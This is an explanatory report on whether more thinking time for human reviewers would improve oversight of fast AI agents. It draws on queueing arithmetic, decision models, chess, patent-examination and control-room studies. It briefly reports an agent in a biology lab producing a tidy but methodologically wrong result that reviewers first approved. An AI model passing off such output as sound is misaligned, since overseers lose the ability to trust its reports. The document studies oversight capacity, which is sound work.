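# Whether more thinking time for human overseers would improve oversight of fast AI

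## How much faster than its overseers does AI act, and what would more thinking time mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does or proposes and can correct or stop it. These overseers include the programmer who approves a coding assistant's command before it runs and the auditor who goes through a system's records a month later. Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) examines the European Commission's proposal for what became the EU AI Act, under which the overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions and interrupt it. None of the duties Laux lists specifies how much time an overseer should have to do these things.

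The omission matters more now that many systems are agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result. One organisation can run dozens at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users must now deal with intermediate actions and outputs "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them". One response is speed matching, meaning any change that brings the pace of an AI's actions and the pace of its overseers' thinking closer together. It assumes that people oversee better when they have longer to think, which needs evidence.

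### What an overseer does

Some overseers approve an agent's actions beforehand. The agent stops, asks permission (to delete files or send a payment, for example), and continues only if the overseer says yes. These overseers face indirect time pressure. The agent will wait as long as it has to, but waiting costs money and other requests pile up in the meantime.

Watching and interrupting is harder because the agent keeps acting while the overseer thinks. The overseer has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and when the damage becomes irreversible. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that someone monitoring a live agent must cope with all the information overload of an auditor while the plan keeps changing.

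Auditors review cases afterwards and have no deadline for any single one, though a backlog can grow and the harm may already have happened. People also grade outputs so that developers can train a model on the grades. These graders don't need to decide within seconds, but the budget for their hours is limited. A bad grade can have wider effects than a bad approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which worn-down overseers give poor feedback and developers then train the next model on it.

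Laux separates overseers who can change a decision as an AI system makes it from those who can only correct it later. Time pressure mainly affects people who approve or watch an AI system's actions. It hardly affects what Passi and Singh call steering, which means setting permissions and instructions before an agent starts, because a user can spend hours on that.

### Three meanings of time

"More time" can mean three things. The first is wall-clock time, which is time as the outside world measures it. If an agent asks for permission at 2.00 and gets an answer at 2.10, the decision took ten minutes of wall-clock time, whatever happened in between.

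Deliberation time is the time an overseer can spend on a decision. If a request takes ten minutes to be answered but spends nine and a half of them in a queue, the overseer has thirty seconds to decide. A slower system with a longer queue would not give her more time.

Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does, measured by how long an ordinary human would need to do it. For an ordinary human, it equals deliberation time. A hypothetical mind that ran twenty times faster, such as a software copy of a human brain on fast hardware, would do ten minutes of thinking in thirty seconds of clock time.

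### The speed gap

The crudest comparison is between how fast AI writes and how fast people read. Language models produce text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, a running benchmark of several hundred models, is Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, or about 42,000 words a minute. An adult silently reads English prose at about 240 words a minute, so Mercury 2 writes roughly 175 times faster than a person reads. The second fastest, HyperNova 60B, produces 436 tokens a second, which is about 80 times reading speed. Neither is among the models that Artificial Analysis ranks as the most capable, but a model at a tenth of Mercury 2's speed would still write about 17 times faster than a person reads.

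These ratios are only a rough guide to how fast agents act. Agents spend much of their time waiting for web pages to load and programs to run, which narrows the gap, but running fifty of them side by side widens it again. An overseer also has far more to read than the final answer. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. A person would need half an hour to read it once, without checking anything, while Mercury 2 could generate that many words in about ten seconds.

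Another measure shows how much work people now hand over to AI at once. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

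A horizon of 27 hours measures how long the work would take a human expert, so it is a figure in subjective time. The agent usually finishes much sooner. The horizon matters for oversight because it indicates how much work the reviewer has to check. Someone who has ten minutes to check work that would have taken an expert 27 hours spends one minute for every 162 minutes of expert work. If the trend held and the ten minutes stayed fixed, that ratio would grow about tenfold in a year. The ratio exaggerates the difficulty for software, because checking is often much quicker than doing, especially where an automatic test can settle whether a program works. It exaggerates less in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can verify the result, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

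Researchers dispute how far to trust the horizon figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AIs that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The strongest objection comes from Naam (2026), who in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how staff use AI at work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the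 horizon that OpenAI observed and 41 times Google's. This comparison is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the size of a typical office task, but it does little to reduce the speed gap for overseers, who were slower than AI even on trivia questions.

### How long each review gets

Simple arithmetic ties the overseer's time to the AI's pace. Suppose R reviewers are on duty, the agents make λ requests an hour, and a fraction f of those requests goes to a human. In each hour the reviewers have R hours of attention between them and λf requests to spend it on, so each review gets

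R / (λf) hours.

Take fifty agents that each make 12 requests an hour, and five reviewers who see everything. Then λ is 600, f is 1, and each request gets 5/600 of an hour, or thirty seconds. Every reviewer rules on 120 requests an hour. To give each request ten minutes, twenty times as long, the organisation could change any one of four quantities:

| Lever | Now | For ten minutes a request |
|---|---|---|
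| More reviewers | 5 | 100 |
| Fewer requests reviewed | all | 1 in 20 |
| Slower agents | 600 requests an hour | 30 requests an hour |
| Faster-thinking reviewers | human speed | 20 times human speed |

The effects of these changes multiply, so no single change has to provide the full increase in review time. Doubling the reviewers, sending them half the requests and running the agents at half speed would together increase the time eightfold, to four minutes per request.

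Three of the four options in the table are ordinary management. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, call the underlying problem oversight saturation and advise organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the organisation should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They also recommend sorting requests by risk, so that automated rules handle small, reversible actions. In the example, however, 19 requests in 20 would go through under the sorting rule, and any harmful one among them would pass without human review. Reviewers who think twenty times faster do not exist, but the table includes them because some proposals for speed matching depend on them. Amplification would instead combine many short human or AI judgements to do the work of a much longer deliberation.

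Real reviewers would have less time per review than R/(λf), because that formula assumes they are never idle, and a team that is never idle cannot absorb a rush of requests. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard queueing formula for five people sharing one queue gives an average wait of about one and a half times the average review length when they are busy 90% of the time. At 98%, the wait is more than nine times the average review length. Prompt answers therefore require reviews noticeably shorter than R/(λf).

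The formula also treats the agents' pace as fixed, but requiring approval beforehand can slow them down. If an agent works for four and a half minutes, asks permission and waits idle for the answer, it makes 12 requests an hour with thirty-second reviews. With ten-minute reviews, each cycle takes fourteen and a half minutes and the agent makes about four requests an hour. Roughly 35 reviewers could then keep up with all fifty agents. The figure of 100 applies only if agents do other work while they wait. The organisation would need 65 fewer reviewers but would lose about two thirds of the agents' output. If it required ten-minute reviews without hiring more reviewers, the queue would slow the agents by the full factor of twenty.

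### What would count as better oversight

An overseer can approve an output or action that should have been rejected (a false approval) or block one that was fine (a wrong rejection). Anyone can eliminate false approvals by rejecting everything, so a count of false approvals means little without a count of wrong rejections.

Suppose that 12 of the 600 requests in an hour deserve rejection, and that reviewers with thirty seconds per request catch six of them but also reject ten of the 588 good ones. If ten minutes per request lets them catch ten bad requests while still rejecting about ten good ones, they have become better at telling good from bad. If they catch ten but also reject 150 good requests because they now distrust everything, they have only become stricter, which they could have done in thirty seconds. Better oversight therefore means fewer false approvals without many more wrong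 rejections or too much delay. How much delay is acceptable depends on the action, and ten minutes is reasonable before an irreversible bank transfer but not before a spelling correction. Interventions can also do harm. Laux reports that the European Parliament, in its amendments, told overseers not to interfere where doing so would increase risk or hurt performance.

The errors themselves have two components. Noise varies at random from one judgement to the next and shrinks when one averages judgements. Bias points the same way each time and does not shrink. Let several reviewers estimate, independently, the chance that an action will do harm. If they share a bias b and their noise has standard deviation σ, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

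b² + σ²/n.

If reviewers share a tendency to guess ten percentage points too low, and each guess also has twenty points of random noise, one reviewer is typically off by about 22 points. Averaging sixteen reviewers' guesses reduces the error to about 11 points, but averaging a thousand still leaves it at about ten. More thinking time could affect either the shared bias or the noise, but it may not reduce both.

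The most important bias in checking machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It makes reviewers more likely to approve what they should reject, and a second reviewer who shares it offers weak protection. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. People can also distrust sound algorithmic advice, and Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on both tendencies.

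A laboratory case observed by Passi and Singh shows how a false approval can happen. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the permitted tolerance, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they went back over its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer who had time to check only the output would have approved it. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had a record of the agent's procedure and used the time to examine it.

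An organisation can measure how much time pressure weakens its oversight. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. For real past cases, they suggest having people judge each case with sufficient time and resources, then comparing those verdicts with what reviewers catch under the normal load. The difference estimates how many errors reviewers miss because they are rushed. This comparison treats the slower verdict as correct, which is safe only if people become more accurate when they think for longer.

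## How does accuracy change as a person thinks for longer?

People who decide quickly tend to make more mistakes than people who take longer over the same kind of decision. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. Researchers have since found the tradeoff in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. For oversight, the important questions are how much accuracy each extra minute adds and when extra minutes stop adding any.

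### Thinking as the accumulation of evidence

The standard mathematical account grew out of statistical work during the Second World War on problems such as whether to reject a batch of goods. An inspector tests one item after another, and each result shifts the odds a little. The drift-diffusion model describes a person making up her mind in much the same way, except that the evidence arrives continuously. At any moment she has a running total, x, which is positive if the evidence so far favours the right answer and negative if it favours the wrong one. Over a short time dt the total changes by

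dx = v dt + s dW.

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up. The noise s is the size of the random fluctuations around that average, and dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance dt. If she must answer at time t, she picks whichever answer the total favours. By then the total follows a normal distribution with mean vt and standard deviation s√t, so the chance that she is right is

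Φ(v√t/s),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, derive this result and prove that no other way of using the same evidence makes fewer errors at a fixed deadline.

The evidence grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only with the square root of time, so halving the noise relative to the evidence takes four times as long. Suppose v/s is 0.5 per square-root minute. A reviewer's accuracy is then 64% after thirty seconds, 69% after one minute, 84% after four, 94% after ten and 98% after sixteen. The first minute adds 19 percentage points to the 50% expected from guessing, the next three minutes add 15, and the next twelve add only 14.

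These numbers are illustrative, and the value of 0.5 is invented. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) advises using the model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A reviewer who reads an agent's log, forms a suspicion and then tests it goes through several stages over several minutes. The model is still useful for working out what would make the curve steeper or flatter.

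A fixed deadline wastes time. People usually choose when to stop, and in the model they do so once the running total reaches a threshold z on either side. A higher threshold makes them slower but, as Heitz explains, gives the noise more time to average out. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate as 1/(1 + e^(2vz/s²)) and the average decision time as (z/v) tanh(vz/s²). With v/s still at 0.5, someone who sets her threshold to be right 94% of the time needs about five minutes on average, compared with ten under a fixed deadline, because she can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An organisation that made its reviewers spend exactly ten minutes on every request would therefore use about twice as many hours as it needed, provided that the reviewers can tell how sure they ought to be.

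### When more time stops helping

So far every case has had equally good evidence. Real cases differ, and Ratcliff and McKoon allow for this by letting the drift vary from one case to the next around its average v, with standard deviation η. The variation adds η²t² to the variance of the running total, on top of the s²t from the noise. Accuracy at time t becomes

Φ(vt/√(s²t + η²t²)).

As t grows, the noise term becomes negligible and accuracy levels off at Φ(v/η). If η equals v, this limit is 84%, because the drift is positive in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, the available evidence favours the wrong answer, and studying it for longer makes the person more likely to give that answer.

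The last column below shows what happens if v/s is −0.5 in every case, so that all the evidence is misleading.

| Minutes | Equally good evidence in every case | Evidence of varying quality | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 63% | 36% |
| 1 | 69% | 67% | 31% |
| 4 | 84% | 76% | 16% |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 6% |
| 16 | 98% | 81% | 2% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 83% | under 0.1% |

The laboratory agent used one fruit fly to represent the whole group, and its output file was misleading evidence of this kind. A reviewer who studied only that file would have become more confident in a faulty result the longer she looked. In the model's terms, adding the record of the agent's steps changes v from negative to positive, which extra time cannot do.

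The middle column matters most for anyone planning to give overseers more time. Extending a review from thirty seconds to ten minutes raises accuracy by 30 points if the evidence is equally good throughout, but by only 17 if its quality varies. Beyond ten minutes, extra time adds almost nothing when quality varies, and an organisation would gain more from better logs than from longer reviews.

### Rare harmful requests need more time

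The table also assumes that the reviewer starts with no opinion. Most requests from a working agent are fine, and reviewers know it. Ratcliff and McKoon describe one way to model this, in which the running total starts nearer the answer that is usually right, so the opposite answer takes more evidence and time.

The effect can be very large. In the earlier example, 12 of 600 requests an hour should be rejected, so the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of a request before anyone has read it. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, her evidence is equally good in every case, and v/s is again 0.5. With one minute per request, she should approve almost everything, because a minute of evidence almost never outweighs odds of 49 to 1. She would be right 98% of the time but would catch almost none of the bad requests. With four minutes she would catch about two of the twelve, with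 ten minutes about eight, and with sixteen about ten. At each of these longer times, she would wrongly reject only about one of the 588 good requests.

She could also decide that a false approval is 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That would cancel the odds and return her to the table's neutral starting point. With thirty seconds, she would catch 64% of the bad requests but block 36% of the good ones, which is more than 200 an hour. With ten minutes, she would catch 94% of the bad requests and block about 33 good ones an hour. So a rushed reviewer with weak evidence must either approve nearly everything or block many legitimate requests, while more time lets her avoid both.

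### Experiments on time pressure

In *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance*, Szalma, Hancock and Quinn (2008) combined 827 effect sizes from 125 references to study how people perform when they face deadlines or are otherwise hurried. Overall, time pressure slightly harmed performance. It made people faster but less accurate on both perceptual and cognitive tasks. In the few studies of movement tasks they found, it slowed people down and had no clear effect on accuracy.

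The small overall figure probably understates how much time pressure harms oversight, because it averages measures of speed and accuracy. Time pressure improved speed on most tasks but reduced accuracy, which is what mainly matters to someone who wants fewer false approvals. Szalma and colleagues also found large differences between studies, so the average poorly predicts the effect on any one task.

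People who are inclined to think things through tend to make slightly better decisions. *Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) pooled 89 samples with 17,704 participants and found a correlation of 0.11 between a reflective thinking style and decision performance, so differences in reflectiveness accounted for only about 1% of the differences in performance. Time pressure weakened the link, as we would expect if reflective people do better partly because they use the time they have. However, the study compares different people, and reflective people may differ from others in many other ways.

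Time pressure sometimes improves people's predictions. In the experiments in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned by experience which of two outcomes tended to follow a cue. In one of four comparisons, time pressure improved their performance by leading them to predict the likelier outcome more often. In two others it changed their choices without making them better or worse, and in the last it made them worse. Predicting the likelier outcome more often improves accuracy because, if one outcome occurs at random 70% of the time, someone who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time, while someone who predicts it on only 70% of occasions, to match its frequency, will be right 58% of the time. The participants' choices were consistent with a shortcut in which they chose the outcome that matched the cue and ignored how accurate the cue was.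 Such a shortcut does well only when it happens to favour the likelier outcome.

An overseer's shortcuts can also fail in unusual cases. The rule "approve anything that only reads files" is quick and usually right, and ten minutes' thought might add nothing to it until an agent asks to read a file of passwords.

### The same chess players in fast and slow games

Most laboratory tasks are simple, and the participants are seldom experts. Professional chess players, by contrast, are experts who work on hard problems for high stakes. A clock records how long they take, and computer programs much stronger than any human can grade each move.

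Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared how 20 chess grandmasters played in standard and blitz tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in 1998 and 1999. Players had an average of three minutes a move in standard games and seven and a half seconds in blitz. The study included only pairs of opponents who had met in both formats, which left 104 pairs of games. The chess program Fritz scored each move by how much worse it was than the best available move, in units of roughly one pawn.

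The players did clearly worse in blitz. Fritz found a better move than the player's on 27% of moves in blitz and 20% in standard games, and these errors averaged 1.45 pawns in blitz and 0.98 in standard games. Over all the moves that Fritz scored, the expected loss was 0.38 pawns a move in blitz and 0.20 in standard games. Eighteen of the 20 players had a higher expected loss in blitz.

The result is strong evidence that time pressure hurts even the best experts, since the same people faced the same opponents. Twenty-four times as much time removed about a quarter of the errors and nearly half the total loss. Players avoided errors on 73% of their moves at seven and a half seconds and 80% at three minutes. The simplest drift-diffusion model, which assumes equally good evidence in every case, would predict a rise from 73% to above 99%. This comparison is rough, because chess is not a choice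 between two options and players also think while their opponent's clock is running. Still, a curve that levels off fits these grandmasters' results much better than one that climbs towards perfect accuracy.

Some older studies that seemed to show experts hardly need time are weak evidence for that claim. Vidulich and Tsang discuss one by Burns, who found that players' ranks in blitz tournaments accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their ranks on ratings from slower games. This shows only that the best slow players also tend to be the best fast players, since the ranking would stay the same if everyone played equally worse in blitz. In another study, by Calderwood and colleagues, three weaker players suffered under time pressure while three chess masters seemed unaffected. The sample was tiny, and the expert who graded the moves failed to tell the masters from the weaker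 players in the slow games, which casts doubt on the grading.

Moxley and colleagues came closest to observing the effect of extra thought directly. They gave chess players up to five minutes to find the best move in a position, asked them to think aloud, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the move she finally chose. Final moves were better than first moves for both stronger and weaker players, especially in difficult positions. Stronger players kept their first move in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. Each comparison involves the same player and the same position, so differences in skill or difficulty cannot explain the improvement.

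### Why slower moves are often worse

A much larger study appears to point in the opposite direction. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional chess games. They recorded how long each move took and whether a chess engine judged it best, then compared moves by the same player within the same game. In classical games, which allow at least two hours a player, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move.

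Players spending longer on harder positions could explain this link, so Sunde and colleagues controlled for how many positions the engine had to search, how much better the best move was than the second best, and how much time remained on the clock. With these controls, the link shrank only to 1.8 points a minute. It also appeared in rapid and blitz games, in middle games and endgames, and among players of different strengths. A few instant, obvious moves cannot account for the pattern, because quality fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest in each format.

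The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents this correlation as causal, which the study does not support. The players chose their own thinking times, and they chose to think for longer when they were in difficulty. An engine's measure of difficulty misses much of what makes a position hard for a particular person, such as whether they have seen a similar one before.

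Suppose a chess player faces 100 positions that an engine rates as equally hard. In 50 of them she recognises the idea immediately, moves after one minute and finds the best move 80% of the time. In the other 50 she recognises nothing, thinks for six minutes and finds the best move 50% of the time. Her slow moves are 30 percentage points less accurate than her fast ones. But if she had moved after one minute in the unfamiliar positions, she might have found the best move only 35% of the time. The extra five minutes would then have raised her accuracy by 15 points, even though the correlation between time and accuracy would make them look harmful.

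The drift-diffusion model yields the same pattern when the drift varies from case to case. Errors are then slower than correct answers because, as Bogacz and colleagues explain, most errors occur where the drift is low, and there the accumulated evidence takes longer to reach a threshold. If the drift is the same in every case and the thresholds are equally far from the start, right and wrong answers take equally long on average. Sunde and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way. Stopping later brings in more information, which improves the decision, but people stop early when the evidence is strong or when they understand the position quickly. In their data, this selection lowers the accuracy of slower decisions by more than the extra information raises it.

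Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, players did better when they had more time left. In classical games, an extra hour on the clock was associated with a roughly five-point higher chance of finding the best move. They suggest that players with more time may feel less stress. However, in an earlier version of the study with about 80,000 moves, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) reported that players with more time left made worse moves until the analysis accounted for the time spent on each move. Some of the apparent benefit of more time left may also come from easier positions, because a player with an hour left who moves after thirty seconds has probably found the position easy, whereas a player with two minutes left may have had to move quickly regardless.

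Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship chess matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, but among those quick moves, the expected loss was much higher when the player had five minutes or less before the deadline. Players sped up as they approached move 40, and their losses grew. Over the next five moves, after receiving more time, they slowed down and their losses fell sharply. Because the rules determined when players received more time, this change is better evidence about the effect of time than the length of any single move. The evidence is still imperfect, because a player who blundered badly at move 39 may have resigned before move 41, leaving the better-played games in the sample.

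Slow moves in these chess matches contained more errors than fast ones, but the errors were smaller. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra thought may have prevented worse mistakes in difficult positions. An organisation that reviews AI actions should likewise record both the number of its errors and the harm they do. It could also recheck verdicts that took unusually long. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on a request when she normally needs one probably found it hard. Cutting her off after one minute because slow verdicts are often wrong would be a serious misreading of the chess data.

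### Gains over hours

Checking a long piece of an agent's work can take a day, much longer than the minutes spent on a chess move. METR's RE-Bench (2024) measured how much experts improve over hours on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. In total, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. By the end, 82% of the attempts had scored higher than the starting code, and 24% had matched or beaten a strong reference solution.

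METR compared the experts with the AI agents of the time. With two hours on each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. Since the agents' scores did not fall with more time, the experts' average must have risen more than fourfold between two hours and eight, a far steeper gain than the grandmasters made from their extra minutes.

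METR's 32-hour score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so only the rise from two hours to eight shows what individuals gain from more time. The best of four attempts would score higher than a typical one even if nobody worked for longer, by about one standard deviation if scores followed a normal distribution. Picking the best attempt also requires a reliable way to score them, which RE-Bench provides and an overseer often lacks.

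That rise was probably so steep partly because the experts could run their code, see the score and try again, which gave them new evidence throughout the eight hours. A reviewer who can only reread a finished report gets no new evidence, so her accuracy is likely to level off much sooner. The experts also had to understand an unfamiliar problem before they could improve anything, which would explain why they achieved so little in two hours.

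The agents' results in this comparison are now out of date. In 2024, agents fell behind the experts somewhere between two and eight hours, whereas Kinniment and colleagues reported 27-hour horizons in 2026. The newer results don't change how much the experts gained between two and eight hours, but they make the time needed to understand a task more important for oversight. A reviewer may need an hour or more to see how a piece of work that long fits together, even in a field she knows. If she has ten minutes, she could spend all of them trying to understand the work and approve it without having checked any of it.

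## Do professional reviewers and operators make fewer mistakes when they have longer?

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office often run out of time before checking anything but still have to give an answer. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the office's records to study which answer they tend to give, following about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions between 2002 and 2012.

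A patent examiner must decide whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious to people in the field. She reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), compares them with the invention, writes to the applicant and considers the reply. This takes nineteen hours on average, spread over several years. Her job resembles checking a long piece of an AI agent's work before approving it.

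### Promotions that cut examiners' time

The Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on each application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence inventions has 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

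Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after these promotions, so lasting differences in strictness between examiners cannot explain the results. Promoted examiners probably did not receive better applications either, because supervisors assign applications roughly at random within each technical group.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. Examiners at the highest grade, who had about half as much time per application as those at the lowest, granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications. The difference was 10.3 points when Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience. Both differences are large for an office that granted 68% of applications overall.

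Promotion also brings experience, higher pay and less supervision. Experience seems to lower grant rates, because examiners who stayed long enough at one grade began to grant fewer patents, until the next promotion raised their grant rate again. Pay is an unlikely cause, since examiners also get regular pay rises within a grade without losing any review time, and their grant rates don't keep increasing with those rises.

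Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation, because examiners at the top grade sign off their own decisions and supervisors may informally relax their checks before that. Frakes and Wasserman reply that rejections for obviousness fell most. These take longer than rejections on any other ground, because the examiner must usually piece together several earlier sources and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Frakes and Wasserman argue that a shortage of time explains this pattern better than laziness does. The argument has some force, but a lazy examiner might also drop the most laborious work first.

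### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

A higher grant rate could mean that examiners had been too strict before. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman studied about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these US patents, 44% succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents granted by examiners at the highest grade were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both than patents granted by examiners at the lowest.

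A seven-point fall in the average implies that the extra patents were much weaker than the rest. Suppose an examiner used to grant 60 of every 100 applications, and half of those 60 would also have succeeded at both foreign offices. With less time, she grants the same 60 and 15 more, and the share that would succeed at both foreign offices falls from 50% to 43%. That is about 32 of the 75 patents, compared with 30 of the original 60, so only about two of the 15 extra patents would have succeeded at both.

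If the foreign offices were right, giving this examiner her time back would prevent 13 false approvals but cause two wrong rejections. Rejecting 15 of the 75 at random would instead block six or seven good patents. The numbers of applications are invented, and foreign offices make mistakes too, so a refusal abroad does not prove that a US patent is invalid. Still, the comparison suggests that the extra applications examiners reject when they have more time are mostly ones they should reject.

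### How a lack of time becomes a false approval

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who cannot give a reason for refusing must grant it, so an unfinished search ends in approval. Granting is also quicker because it requires almost no written justification, whereas even a vague rejection takes longer to write and invites a reply that the examiner must deal with. Time pressure therefore biases examiners toward granting patents, in addition to causing random errors.

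The formal rule is the opposite for an AI agent that asks permission, because the agent waits until someone approves. But the effort can be just as unequal, since a reviewer can approve with one click but may have to work out what is wrong and what the agent should do instead in order to refuse. An organisation could let requests lapse when nobody has had time to check them properly. A shortage of time would then cause delays and wrong rejections, which are usually easier to reverse than a harmful action.

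Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as the lowest grade gets, the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. On a fixed budget, it would also process fewer applications and the backlog would grow. They do not claim to know which time allowance is best.

### Drug patents and the two extra hours

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), a later study of drug patents by Frakes and Wasserman, helps show when examiners need the time. It separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or the form (capsule or cream, for example). After a typical promotion, an examiner's grant rate rose, and the share of her secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about ten percentage points. Patents on active ingredients showed no such effect.

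The likely reason is that a chemical structure defines exactly what the examiner has to search for, so she can finish in the shorter time. It is harder to establish whether a new way of giving a known drug was obvious. The effect of promotion was also weaker when the US examiner might have had access to the European office's search report, so extra hours mattered most to examiners who had to find the evidence themselves.

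In 2010 the Patent Office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary patents improved on the measures that Frakes and Wasserman used. Examiners did not have to be promoted to get this extra time, so the improvement is good evidence that relaxed supervision doesn't explain everything. But the office also changed how examiners earned credit and how it appraised them that year, so this was not a clean experiment.

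Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving patent examiners 50% more time to review secondary drug patents would save more in later lawsuits than it would cost the patent office. They also calculate that one year of such reviews would bring forward competition from cheaper generics by a total of 16.9 years across the affected drugs. They caution that lower expected profits could discourage companies from developing some new drugs, so the total benefit remains uncertain.

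### How engineers model time in control rooms

Operators of nuclear or chemical plants may have only minutes to work out what has gone wrong, whereas patent examiners have hours. Engineers who assess accident risk therefore estimate how likely an operator is to fail in the time available. One of the best-known methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). In THERP's diagnosis curves, the chance of failure falls as the available time grows.

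In *Human Error Probability Estimation for Process Risk Assessment*, Nespoli and Ditali apply THERP to a surge drum, a tank that evens out the flow of liquid through a chemical plant. The valve that feeds the drum opens by mistake, and a high-flow alarm sounds. The operator tries to control the valve remotely, finds that he can't, and must close a different one. If he doesn't, the liquid rises until a critical alarm sounds. The pressure control then fails as well, and he must stop the feed and shut the unit down before the drum breaks.

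The table gives their estimates for drums that fill at different speeds. They allow for help from a second operator and the shift supervisor.

| Speed of the accident | Time to close the valve | Chance of failing to close it | Time to shut down after the critical alarm | Chance of failing to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 50 minutes | 0.05% | 100 minutes | 0.01% |
| Slow | 30 minutes | 0.1% | 60 minutes | 0.01% |
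| Intermediate | 10 minutes | 10% | 20 minutes | 1% |
| Fast | 5 minutes | 50% | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Very fast | under 1 minute | 100% | under 1 minute | 100% |

The operator is 500 times less likely to miss the valve with thirty minutes than with five. This is a far larger improvement than the chess grandmasters gained from having 24 times as long per move. One reason may be that the operator only has to recognise a fault covered by his training and manual, whereas a chess player may have to find an idea that nobody has shown her.

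The overall risk is less certain than the table suggests. Nespoli and Ditali multiply the chances of the separate failures, which gives the operator a 5% chance of failing to stop the fast accident (50% of 10%). This assumes that missing the valve does not make the operator more likely to miss the shutdown. But an operator who has misunderstood the situation once will probably keep misunderstanding it, which would make the true risk higher.

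Nespoli and Ditali also repeated the calculation with a method called HEART. For an operator with thirty minutes to close the valve, it gave a 7% chance of failure, 70 times the THERP figure. They describe the two sets of results as substantially in agreement, which overstates the agreement for that step.

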